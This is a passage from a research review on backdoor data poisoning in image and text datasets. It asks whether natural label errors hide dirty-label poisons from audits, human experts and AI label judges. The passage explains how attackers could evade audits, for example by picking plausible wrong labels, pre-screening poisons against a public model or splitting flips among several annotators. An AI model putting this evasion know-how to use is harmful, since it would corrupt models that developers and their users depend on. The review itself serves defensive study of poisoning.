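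- *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked patched images with wrong labels at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The higher the rate, the faster the loss on the poisons fell.

Neither result shows what happens to held-out images. But a backdoor is useful to an attacker only because it works on new images, so it would probably work on the held-out ones too. The main uncertainty is whether each model is trained on enough poisons to learn the backdoor.

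One way to avoid the problem is to use features that a network learned without labels. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) points out that such a network can't learn to connect the trigger with the attacker's class. It also predicts that a small pattern will have little effect on the features, so a truck image with the trigger should still resemble other truck images. The method then removes images whose labels differ from a prediction based on those features, such as one made from their nearest neighbors.

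### Poisons planted among other label errors

A direct test of whether label errors hide poisons would plant the same poisons in a clean and a noisy version of a dataset, run the same audit on both, and compare how many poisons the audit misses. CIFAR-10N would suit this test well because its human labeling errors are known. WebVision, a large collection of web photographs labeled by search query, would be more realistic. No published experiment seems to have run this test on either dataset.

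Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment, in *VDC*. They planted 4,500 dirty-label poisons in CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 9%, and gave another 10% of the dataset artificial wrong labels. They repeated this with six different triggers and measured what share of all the bad labels each of 13 methods found.

Confident learning found 36.3% of the bad labels on average. In a separate test with no poisons and 40% of the labels reassigned at random, it found 85.1%. The results do not separate poisons from other errors, but the method may have missed the poisons. For five of the six triggers, it found between 33% and 34% of the bad labels, even though the triggers were very different. Poisons made up about 47% of the bad labels, so a method that found about 64% of the ordinary errors and none of the poisons would score just under 34%.

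One would expect that pattern if the model had learned the backdoors and predicted the poisoned labels. But it is weak evidence for the cross-validation failure, because Zhu and colleagues do not state whether the predictions were out-of-sample. A model that had simply memorized its training labels might produce a similar result.

Detectors designed to find poisons also seemed to do much worse on the mixed data. Zhu and colleagues cite the detector SCAn, which went from finding 95.5% of the poisons to finding 46.3% of all the bad labels. These percentages measure different things, because SCAn doesn't look for ordinary label errors. The third column below shows the share of bad labels each detector would find if it caught the same share of poisons as before and no other errors. Confusion training comes from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), and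 D-BR is another poison detector.

| Detector | Poisons found, no other errors present | Expected share of all bad labels | Actual share of all bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 95.5% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Confusion training | 97.9% | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| SPECTRE | 77.2% | 36.6% | 25.1% |
| D-BR | 51.1% | 24.2% | 10.7% |

SCAn and confusion training, which both had 2,000 trusted images, did about as well as expected, so the extra label errors apparently did little or nothing to hide the poisons from them. SPECTRE and D-BR, which had no trusted images, fell well short of expectation, so the errors may have hidden some poisons from them. But even without the extra errors, SPECTRE's results ranged from 8% to 97% depending on the trigger, so its average may not mean much.

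Zhu and colleagues' own method uses a multimodal language model to answer questions about each picture, then compares the answers with the label. It found 99.4% of the bad labels and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the good ones. The method does not train on the dataset, so neither the poisons nor the other errors can distort it.

This experiment is still some way from a direct test, because it used 45 times as many poisons as the standard example, which has 100, and its label errors were artificial. People mostly confuse similar classes, and this probably matters, since in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset in the Presence of Data Poisoning?* (2022), 1,000 cats relabeled as dogs were much harder to deal with than the random flips used in most research on noisy labels.

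Other studies have tested parts of the question. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) mislabeled up to 30% of its detector's small reference set, and the detector still worked. But those errors were not in the training data, where they could have hidden poisons. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that attacks can work on uncurated data, but this result does not establish whether an audit of that data would find them.

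Chen and colleagues observed a kind of cover that came from uneven class sizes rather than label errors. Some people in their face recognition data already had far more pictures than others, so an unusually large class was not evidence of an attack.

Results on the original CIFAR-10 labels can't fill this gap, because those labels are unusually clean. Suppose Dey and Islam had planted their 1,500 flips among the roughly 4,500 natural errors that a majority vote leaves in CIFAR-10N, and an audit had ranked all 6,000 bad labels first, in random order. Deleting the top 2,981 images, as in the truck attack, would remove about half of the flips and leave about 750, more than the 500 with which FLIP reached 87% attack success.

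Natural errors might provide no cover if the auditor instead deleted every image whose neighbors mostly disagree with its label. This rule doesn't limit the number of deletions, so more natural errors would mean more deletions, and the poisons could still be among them.

Natural errors can also mislead the neighbor check, mainly where they are concentrated. In CIFAR-10N, they are most concentrated among trucks and automobiles, so a truck that an attacker relabels "automobile" would have quite a few neighbors with the same wrong label, and fewer than half of its neighbors might disagree with it. A truck relabeled "deer" would have far fewer neighbors that share its wrong label.

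FLIP might also need to flip more labels when thousands of the other labels are wrong, because it chooses its flips on the assumption that those labels are correct. A direct test would therefore require retraining the model on the noisy labels as well as counting the poisons that the audit missed.

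## Experiments with wrong labels that look like honest mistakes

Natural label errors are mostly between similar classes, so an attacker could try to hide poison samples by giving them the label of a similar class. In the experiments so far, more plausible wrong labels are harder to detect but produce a weaker backdoor. The backdoor is much weaker when the attacker can change only labels, but the loss seems much smaller when the attacker can also put a trigger in the training images.

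### How many images could take a given wrong label

Dey and Islam counted how many wrong labels would pass their neighbor check when it uses the frozen image encoder. For every dog in the CIFAR-10 training set, they counted how many of its 20 nearest neighbors were labeled "cat". If at least 10 were, an attacker could relabel the dog "cat" without the check flagging it. They repeated the count for all 90 ordered pairs of classes and for two looser limits.

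| Wrong label | At least 10 of 20 neighbors agree | At least 6 agree | At least 2 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs as cats | 265 | 527 | 1,164 |
| Trucks as automobiles | 83 | 164 | 425 |
| Cats as dogs | 82 | 314 | 1,223 |
| Automobiles as trucks | 72 | 143 | 402 |
| Trucks as deer | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each class has 5,000 images, and only 265 of the dogs, about 5%, could plausibly be labeled "cat". Dogs labeled "cat" are by far the easiest case. For 29 of the 90 pairs, no image could take the wrong label and still agree with half of its neighbors. FLIP flips 1,500 labels in these experiments, nearly six times the number of plausible dogs. Even with the loosest limit in the table, there are too few dogs to supply that many flips.

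The encoder's plausible errors partly match the ones people make, such as confusing trucks with automobiles.

The counts probably understate how many labels an attacker could flip without the neighbor check catching them. Dey and Islam computed the counts from correct labels, but nearby images with flipped labels count as agreeing neighbors for one another. Natural errors can mislead the check in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured how much the counts would grow on a noisy dataset.

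After the prototype check, attack success was still about 24% whether the count was 72, 82 or 265. The attack disappeared for trucks labeled "deer", which had a count of zero, but Dey and Islam trained models on no other pair with that count.

### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's encoder, scoring code and threshold. The attacker still used FLIP's ratings to choose which labels to flip, but only among images whose new label stayed below a set level of suspicion.

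For trucks labeled "deer", the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% without a limit to 1.7% when at least 2 of an image's 20 neighbors had to have the new label, and to 0.2% when at least 10 had to. For dogs labeled "cat", success fell gradually as the limit tightened, because some plausible flips were always available.

The ranking of the two audits also reversed. The prototype check had done better against an attacker who ignored it, but when the attacker tried to evade it, it caught only 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack, while the neighbor check caught 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbor check was also much harder to evade. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the prototype check but only 5 that passed the neighbor check. Dey and Islam attribute this to the neighbor check's coarse score, a count out of 20, which gives an attacker little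 to fine-tune.

Using an audit that the attacker had not prepared for made little difference to the retrained model, however. In this test on the dog attack, each audit deleted 5% of the dataset:

| Audit the attacker tried to evade | Audit the defender used | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor check | Neighbor check | 13.8% |
| Neighbor check | Prototype check | 15.8% |
| Prototype check | Prototype check | 24.2% |
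| Prototype check | Neighbor check | 22.2% |

Without deletion, attack success was only about four or five percentage points higher. The unrestricted attack succeeded 94.7% of the time, so choosing plausible labels reduced the attack's success far more than the audits did.

On these figures, hiding from the prototype check did not raise the attacker's success rate, and hiding from the neighbor check lowered it by about 40 points. The unrestricted dog attack still succeeded about 24% of the time after the prototype check and 53.6% after the neighbor check, with slightly more deletions.

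The attacker in these experiments could choose which images to flip but had to keep the new labels FLIP had assigned, and did not rerun FLIP's search with the limit in place. A more capable attacker might do better, so Dey and Islam present their results as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

### Wrong labels that a model learns first

An attacker can also hide wrong labels from a loss ranking without making them plausible. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) designed label errors to defeat noise-robust training, a family of methods intended to produce accurate models from partly wrong labels. Many of these methods rely on models learning correct labels before wrong ones.

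Zhang and colleagues created the errors by training a network on correct labels and tracking which class it gave the lowest probability for each image. They then used that class as the wrong label for the images where this probability was lowest. The resulting errors form clusters far from the boundaries between classes, whereas honest mistakes tend to be near those boundaries. A cluster of similar images with the same wrong label is easy to learn, and after a few passes through the data, the wrong labels had a lower loss than the correct ones.

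Zhang and colleagues tested 11 noise-robust methods. One of them, DivideMix, splits the training set into a low-loss and a high-loss group and discards the labels of the high-loss group. The table lists the best accuracy that some of the methods reached on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong.

| Training method | Random errors | Errors that depend on the image | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9% | 78.9% | 58.8% |
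| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.8% | 58.4% |
| SOP | 95.6% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| ProMix | 97.0% | 91.3% | 48.4% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8% | 89.7% | 86.7% |

On BadLabel, DivideMix and ProMix did no better than ordinary training, though both did much better on random errors. SOP was the best of the 11 methods, at 66.3%.

The last row shows Robust DivideMix, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. The wrong labels were easy to learn, but when the researchers slightly altered every label in the direction that most increased its loss, the loss of the wrong labels rose above that of the correct ones. Robust DivideMix uses this difference to pick out a set of mostly correct labels early in training, then treats the other images as unlabeled. With 60% of the labels wrong, it reached 76.5%, compared with 42.6% for the best of the other methods. But with 80% random errors, it reached only 61.6%, compared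 with 82.0% for the original DivideMix.

These experiments do not closely resemble a hidden attack. The lowest error rate was 20%, or 10,000 labels in CIFAR-10, ten times as many as in FLIP's main experiment. Even at that rate, the damage was uneven, and ProMix still reached 95% accuracy. BadLabel also has no trigger and lowers the model's overall accuracy, which an ordinary test would reveal.

People would probably spot BadLabel's errors easily, since each image clearly shows its true class and has a label to which a model gave a very low probability. Comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbors in a frozen encoder's embedding space should also find most of the errors, unless there are so many that an image's neighbors share its wrong label. No published work seems to have tested BadLabel against human review or this neighbor check.

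Later work on natural-looking errors shows that loss can also fail as a test of labels for the opposite reason. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* finds that when damage to an image, such as blur, makes a wrong label plausible, a model can learn the wrong label as easily as a correct one. DivideMix and a similar method, Co-Teaching, failed in the same high-noise settings. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, whether the error is plausible or absurd.

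### Triggers that some images already have

Other label-only backdoors use a natural feature of the images as the trigger, and the attacker simply relabels the images that have it.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* presents such an attack as a challenge to the common belief that companies can safely outsource the labeling of their own images. Companies that do this tend to assume that a few wrong labels barely affect a model and that a backdoor requires edited images. The trigger is a faint pattern in one corner, which the attacker can later add to other images. In the main experiments, 5% of the training images had the pattern, and the attacker labeled them all as one class.

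| Dataset and model | Success on images that already had the pattern | Success on images the attacker altered |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |

When the attacker relabeled only 2% of the CIFAR-10 images, most altered images no longer triggered the backdoor, though images that already had the pattern often did. The paper does not establish whether the attack would work against existing defenses or when training heavily distorts the images.

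So the belief is wrong in principle, but these labels don't look like honest mistakes. The CIFAR-10 images relabeled as "frog", the attacker's class, came from all nine other classes, with trucks somewhat overrepresented. If the pattern were equally common in every class, about 2,250 images of other things would be labeled "frog", alongside 5,000 real frogs. Almost a third of the "frog" labels would be wrong, so a random sample of 20 would contain about six errors.

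### Lost accuracy as a warning sign

Attacks that use a natural feature as the trigger usually make the model less accurate on ordinary images. The feature appears about as often in test images as in training images, and the model misclassifies many of the test images that contain it. A patch the attacker invents appears in almost no ordinary photograph, so a model can learn "patch means bird" without making mistakes in normal use.

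The size of the loss in accuracy follows roughly from the figures for the convolutional network. If 5% of test images have the pattern, about 4.5% have it and are not frogs. The model classified 89.9% of these images as frogs, which makes about 4% of all its predictions wrong. It would have misclassified some of them anyway, so the loss is a little smaller than 4%.

FLIP also lowers accuracy, although its trigger is artificial. In Dey and Islam's truck attack, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Of the 1,500 flipped labels, 1,297 were on trucks, so about a quarter of all trucks had wrong labels. This kind of damage is easier to see in the accuracy of a single class. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that FLIP lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average across CIFAR-10, but by 13.3% in the class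 whose images the attacker wanted the model to misclassify.

A developer who checks only overall accuracy can miss severe damage to a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small network to recognize vehicles by sound and relabeled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars. The model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

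The experiment is small, and overall accuracy was a poor measure because a model that always predicted "car" would score about 84%. When Dahme added a trigger to the relabeled recordings, the model mistook the same share of trucks for cars with and without it, so the result was not a backdoor. A table of errors by class would have exposed these errors immediately.

Using accuracy as a warning also requires knowing what accuracy to expect. Natural label errors lower accuracy too, so a developer who trains on cheap crowd labels may attribute a three-point loss to ordinary noise. Natural errors can therefore hide an attack's effect on accuracy, even when nobody inspects the training labels. If the dishonest annotator also labeled the test set, some of the model's mistakes would count as correct answers.

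### A label-only attack that costs little accuracy

Xu and colleagues tried to remove this warning sign. They trained an image generator to find a natural variation that is easy for a model to recognize but has little to do with what the picture shows. On most datasets, the variation it found was color. The attacker relabels the images that show this variation most strongly, and later uses the generator to add a stronger version of it to other images.

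Because the variation is easy to learn, the attack needs very few wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, relabeling 0.1% of the images outside the target class, or about 45 images, gave an attack success rate of 98.5%. Xu and colleagues reported that accuracy at that rate fell by 0.2% on average and by at most 0.5% in any class. On CIFAR-100, the same rate gave 45.9% success, and the attack needed 1%, or about 500 images, to reach 96.7%.

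Label-only attacks therefore don't always need the hundreds of wrong labels that FLIP needs. Adding 45 flips to the roughly 270 natural errors in CIFAR-10's original training labels would increase the total by a sixth. A random check of 500 labels would have a 36% chance of including at least one of the flips.

The attacker also needs to see much less of the data. When the attacker had access to 10% of the training images, the new attack reached a 90.3% success rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.4% for FLIP. A single annotator on a large project might well see that much.

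Some audits for label errors did not stop the attack. Xu and colleagues tried confident learning and found that the model was about as confident, or more confident, in the poisons' labels as in many correct ones. One would expect this if the model had learned the trigger. They caution that the result applies only to the settings they tested. Five noise-robust training methods, including DivideMix, also failed to remove the backdoor. Of nine recent backdoor defenses, only one worked well, reducing attack success to 23.9%.

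None of this makes the wrong labels plausible to a person. The generator searches for variations within a class, so the attack favors a truck of an unusual color over a truck that resembles a bird. A reviewer who happened to see that truck labeled "bird" would correct the label. A neighbor check on a frozen encoder would probably flag it too, although there seems to be no published test of this.

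This backdoor is also harder to trigger than one activated by a sticker on a stop sign, because the attacker must run each image through the generator and, in these experiments, supply the image's correct class.

### Plausible labels on images with a trigger

The standard patch attack needs fewer poisons than FLIP, so a shortage of plausible images should matter less. As a rough check, by Dey and Islam's counts, at least 42 deer, 39 birds and 39 cats could be labeled "frog" and still agree with half of their neighbors. Those 120 images are more than the 75 or so patched poisons that Turner and colleagues needed. For the label "cat", dogs alone would supply 265.

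Such images may not make effective poisons, because a patch does little when the label is already correct. An image of a cat that could pass for a frog, labeled "frog", should work better than a correctly labeled image but worse than a truck labeled "bird".

He, Xing and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*. They poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10 (100 images), choosing the images either at random or from those near the boundary of the target class. An image counted as near the boundary if a separate model gave its true class and the target class similar probabilities. The table gives attack success for a patch trigger.

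| Defense | Randomly chosen images | Images near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| STRIP | 0.4% | 23.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 16.8% | 31.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.1% | 24.6% |

Choosing images near the boundary made the attack about six points less successful without a defense and 14 to 24 points more successful with one. The effect was similar but mostly smaller with three other triggers. He et al. also derive the trade-off in a simplified mathematical model, in which a poison closer to its own class makes the backdoor stronger and one closer to the target class is harder to detect as an outlier.

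Requiring plausible labels thus seems to weaken this attack far less than it weakens FLIP, whose success on dogs fell from 94.7% to below 30% when its labels had to pass an audit. This is probably because the patch appears in the training images, so the model can link it directly to the attacker's label. FLIP can change only the labels, and the most useful ones may not be the most plausible.

However, the four defenses look for unusual images, rapid learning or a hidden trigger, and none checks whether a label fits its image. An image may look clear to a person even if a model assigns similar probabilities to two classes. The trade-off is therefore untested in the setting that matters most for cover, where a label audit or human reviewer has to find triggered dirty-label poisons among natural errors.

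A plausible label would also do nothing to hide the patch itself from a reviewer.

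## Human and AI inspectors

Turner and colleagues argued that dirty-label poisons are outliers, so even if they evaded one detection method, a better one would probably flag them for a person, who would notice the wrong labels. Later experiments mostly support this. People and AI models both find most dirty-label poisons when they check every image. Natural label errors probably don't stop an inspector from flagging a poison, but they can make it hard to tell that someone planted it.

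### A test with 48 experts

The strongest evidence against label errors providing cover for poison comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 experts from three data labeling companies. Three experts inspected each dataset, and nobody saw more than one. A web page showed an image with its label, and the expert decided whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

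| Type of attack | Attacks tested | Poisons the experts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Wrong label and a trigger | 10 | 10.8% |
| Clean-label | 5 | over 86% |

The experts caught 91.67% of the label-only poisons and mistakenly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. They flagged less than 14% of the clean-label poisons, so they could barely tell these from clean images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people did no better than chance at picking out correctly labeled poisons, even after a briefing on typical triggers.

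The experts seem to have relied mostly on the labels. On average, they missed slightly more of the poisons from the ten attacks that combined wrong labels with triggers than of those with wrong labels alone, even though some of the triggers were visible patches.

Zeng and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they wanted a small set of trusted images for other defenses. If an expert deleted every flagged image from a label-only dataset, about 1% of the remaining images would still be poisons. In one of their tests, a single poison among 100 trusted images cut the share of poisons a detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%.

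A training set can tolerate more missed poisons. If an expert checked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and missed 10.8% of 100 patched poisons, about 11 would remain, far fewer than the roughly 75 the standard attack needed. To get 75 past the expert, the attacker would have to plant about 700. The expert would then flag more than 600 images with the same patch and label, which would be hard to mistake for accidents.

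### Natural errors and false alarms

The experts' datasets contained very few natural label errors. At the rate the 2021 survey found in CIFAR-10, about five of the 900 other images in each dataset would have had a wrong label.

The next table compares what an expert would find in 1,000 images from three datasets. The second and third columns assume 100 poisons among 50,000 images, and the third uses CIFAR-10N's majority-vote labels, of which 9% are wrong. The estimates assume that experts flag natural errors in the crowd labels as often as they flagged the label-only poisons.

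| Per 1,000 images | Experts' datasets | Original CIFAR-10 labels | CIFAR-10N majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Natural label errors | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Poisons flagged | 92 | 2 | 2 |
| Other images flagged | 82 | 91 | 165 |
| Poisons as a share of all flags | 53% | 2% | 1% |

With the original labels, false alarms hide the poisons far more than natural errors do, but they are fairly easy to dismiss. If a second reviewer dismissed them all, poisons would make up about 27% of the confirmed errors under the original labels and about 2% under the crowd labels. Natural errors therefore matter most once a reviewer has dismissed the false alarms.

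Natural label errors probably wouldn't make an expert overlook a truck labeled "bird", since the expert judges each image on its own. They might even help, because a reviewer who finds one wrong label in every ten images may stay more alert than one who finds one in every 140. But they could also make reviewers more tolerant of bad labels. No published experiment seems to have varied the natural error rate and measured how many poisons people miss.

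The experts also knew they were judging whether images were clean. A reviewer doing routine quality control may check only whether a label is acceptable, and may work faster. In the 2021 survey, crowd workers spent about five seconds on each image and confirmed only about half of the algorithm's flags.

Zeng and colleagues counted the experts' flags but not the reasons for them, so it is unclear how often an expert recognized an attack rather than simply thought a label was wrong. An expert who saw dozens of similar poisons in 1,000 images had a good chance of noticing the pattern, but would see only about two at a poison rate of 0.2%.

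### Trained reviewers on hard images

People are less reliable when the image itself is hard to classify. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, by the group behind ReImageNet, tested this on the group's own annotators, who had already relabeled the validation images of 625 ImageNet classes. The group asked them to look again at the 2,972 images whose original label they had replaced with one or more others.

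For each image, the annotators saw four suggested answers in random order, without knowing where each came from:

- their own first answer
- the original ImageNet label
- the answer of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI
- the answer of SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text

GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the annotators' on about half of these images, or roughly 1,500. In about half of these disagreements, the annotators either switched to GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Where they had first given a single label, they decided in 50.6% of cases that it was completely wrong.

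That error rate is high for trained people, but the disputed images were only about 5% of those they had relabeled. Choosing the right label is also harder than noticing a wrong one. If a reviewer changes the label of a patched truck from "bird" to "automobile", the new label is still wrong, but the model no longer learns from that image to associate the patch with "bird".

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* cites the case study as evidence that models can outperform trained annotators. But the annotators didn't adopt GPT-4o's answer in the other half of the disputes, so the paper considers models far from a reliable replacement. It concludes that people and models do better together than either does alone.

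A smaller test in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often a person misses a wrong label. Guo gave one volunteer 30 ImageNet images on which two earlier relabeling projects agreed, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones. The volunteer accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they felt able to judge (29%) and rejected none of the correct ones.

Zeng and colleagues' experts missed far fewer wrong labels than the volunteer but rejected many more correct ones. The volunteer may have been less suspicious. The errors also differed, since Guo used real ImageNet mistakes, whereas the label-only poisons in the experts' test had randomly chosen wrong labels.

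Zeng and colleagues tested only random flips because they expected flips aimed at a single class to be equally hard to spot, since people judge one image at a time. A person looking at one image can't tell whether the flips share a target, but some targets are more plausible than others. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a cat labeled "dog" is probably harder to catch than a truck labeled "dog". The 8.33% may therefore be too low for an attacker who chooses plausible labels.

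Using several reviewers should help, though less than it would if their errors were independent. If three experts erred independently at the rates in Zeng and colleagues' label-only test, a majority vote would miss 2% of the poisons and wrongly flag 2.3% of the clean images. But reviewers tend to struggle with the same images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* points out that majority voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct biases that annotators share.

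### VDC, a model that questions each label

Checking every image by hand is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues automated the inspection. Their method, VDC, has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions about the given label. For "airplane", one question asks whether the object is designed to fly. VDC adds two general questions, such as a request to describe the image.
2. A multimodal model, which takes both images and text as input, answers the questions from the image alone.
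3. VDC compares these answers with the ones that the label implies, and flags the image if fewer than half match.

On CIFAR-10, this takes six questions per image. VDC found nearly all the bad labels in four tests:

| Bad labels added to CIFAR-10 | Bad labels found | Good labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons (9% of the dataset) | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| Random wrong labels (40%) | 98.8% | 2.6% |
| Labels moved to the next class in the list (40%) | 99.6% | 2.6% |
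| Poisons (9%) and other wrong labels (10%) | 99.4% | 2.8% |

In the mixed test in the last row, the other errors hid almost none of the poisons. Even if every bad label that VDC missed had been a poison, VDC would still have found nearly 99% of the poisons. In the tests with poisons alone, deleting the flagged images and retraining reduced the average attack success rate from 98.0% to 1.6%.

But VDC flags both poisons and natural errors because their labels don't fit the pictures. If it worked equally well on CIFAR-10N's majority-vote labels with 100 poisons added, it would flag about 5,800 images, of which 99 (1.7%) would be poisons. Deleting all the flagged images would then stop the attack without revealing it.

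Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC can't find clean-label poisons, because the labels match the images. The wrong labels in these tests were also artificial, and most were between classes that are easy to tell apart. When Zhu and colleagues used ten dog breeds from ImageNet and changed 40% of the labels to the next breed, VDC found 92% of the wrong labels and flagged 7.9% of the correct ones.

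### AI judges on ImageNet's own errors

Guo tested newer models on natural errors. Guo showed two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, one image at a time, along with dictionary definitions of the given label and of up to four alternatives that other models had proposed. Guo counted an image as mislabeled only if both judges rejected the label.

In the table below, precision is the share of flagged images that had a wrong label, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges found. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard are benchmarks built from images that earlier models got wrong.

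| Images | Share with a wrong label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images that classifiers got wrong | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images taken from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The drop in precision from the first row to the second is less serious than it looks, because half of the images in the first row had wrong labels, which made a flag more likely to be right. The judges wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct labels among the random images, compared with 11% in the first row. The lower recall is more serious, although the random sample contained only 32 errors.

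On ImageNet-A, the judges found one of 14 errors. The same volunteer who missed 29% of the known errors decided that those 14 were errors, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a team could easily overestimate an AI inspector by testing it on one kind of image and using it on another.

Some of the missed errors are due to different standards. Guo compared the AI judges and the 2020 human relabeling by Beyer and colleagues with ReImageNet. On the random images, the human relabeling had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.56. The AI judges had slightly lower recall but much higher precision.

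The judges are much newer than the models in VDC, but they found a far smaller share of the errors, probably because many of ImageNet's natural errors are between similar things, such as two species of snake, and most of Zhu and colleagues' artificial errors weren't. An AI inspector should therefore catch nearly every truck labeled "bird" but may accept many polecats labeled "weasel". The errors left after such an inspection would mostly be plausible ones, so an attacker who had chosen plausible labels would have the most cover.

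If the developer checks labels with a public model, an attacker can run each mislabeled sample through the same model first and plant only those it does not flag.

### Signs that a wrong label is deliberate

A single wrong label, such as a truck labeled "bird", doesn't show intent, because it could be the result of a careless click. Recognizing an attack requires comparing several errors, which none of the inspectors in these experiments had to do.

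The clearest sign of poisoning is a repeated trigger, such as the same checkered patch in the corner of pictures that show unrelated things but share one label. A repeated pattern can also be innocent, like the placeholder pages for unavailable images in RVL-CDIP, but their origin is obvious, unlike that of the corner patch. Many triggers are too faint to see, and a label-only attack adds none to the training data.

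A reviewer can also count the confirmed errors by true class and given label, to see whether images from many unrelated classes share the same wrong label. Statistical tests can show whether such a concentration is larger than expected by chance. Class size is a much weaker clue when the classes in the clean data already differ in size, as they did for Chen and colleagues.

If the developer has recorded who supplied each label, it may be possible to trace the errors to one contributor. A careless worker would probably make mistakes in many classes, while an attacker might mislabel only the images they want in the target class. However, a worker who mistakes polecats for weasels would leave a record similar to the attacker's.

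A group of attackers could divide the wrong labels among themselves so that no one person's record stands out. Labels may also come from a shared teacher model instead of crowd workers, as Dey and Islam note. Every label then has the same source, so tracing errors to a contributor does not help.

Near-duplicates can reveal poisoning if the attacker adds patched copies of images already in the dataset. The original truck image would still have the label "truck", and comparing it with the copy labeled "bird" would expose the patch. Conflicting labels alone are weak evidence, since exact copies in ImageNet's training set often have different labels too. The same small alteration in several copies is much stronger evidence. An attacker can avoid this comparison by patching images that appear nowhere else in the dataset.

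Once a reviewer has recognized a few poisons, finding the rest becomes easier. *SAGE* (2026) describes a defense that starts from a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned, then uses similarity to clean the rest of the dataset. It targets clean-label poisons, which people rarely spot. But if reviewers overwrite wrong labels or delete images without keeping a record, nobody can look for a pattern later.

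## Text labels and preference data

Reviewers catch most dirty-label poisons in image datasets because nearly everyone agrees on whether a picture shows a truck or a bird. People agree much less on whether a comment is toxic, whether a mixed review is positive, or which of two answers is better. This disagreement makes wrong text labels harder to detect, mainly in audits that only count errors. But the most damaging wrong labels often seem to be fairly clear-cut, so a person who read them might still notice.

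### What counts as a wrong text label

If a review praises the acting but complains about the plot, two careful readers may label it differently without either being wrong. In the 2021 survey, workers reached no majority on most of the IMDB reviews counted as errors.

Many text tasks have only two labels. An attacker who mislabels a negative review has to label it positive, which is the same error an honest annotator makes by misreading it. A two-label dataset has none of the unlikely class pairs, such as trucks and birds, that expose a careless attack on an image dataset.

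*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a short text is factually consistent with a source passage, a question with a more definite answer. The researchers had four language models label 160 examples from each of four datasets, using several differently worded prompts, and averaged the models' probabilities to get one answer per example. Where that answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

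| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small samples. The error rates may also be too low because the researchers assumed that a label was correct whenever the models agreed with it.

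Across the four datasets, the researchers agreed with the models in roughly 84 of 182 disagreements, so a disagreement alone was weak evidence of an error. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

Even the experts found the task hard. Before discussion, they agreed on 75.7% of the 222 examples they both judged, and afterward on 93.2%. Crowd workers agreed with one another 60.5% of the time on a broader set of 400 examples, which Nahum and colleagues calculated was barely more than expected by chance.

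In one mislabeled example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to check is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label, "inconsistent", is wrong, but a reviewer has to read both texts to see that. A hurried reviewer would probably miss many errors like this.

Nahum and colleagues also tried deleting or reversing the training labels that the models' predictions most confidently contradicted. Models trained on the resulting data performed up to 4% better. If some of those labels had been poisons, the cleanup would have neutralized them while treating them as ordinary mistakes.

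### A hundred examples about James Bond

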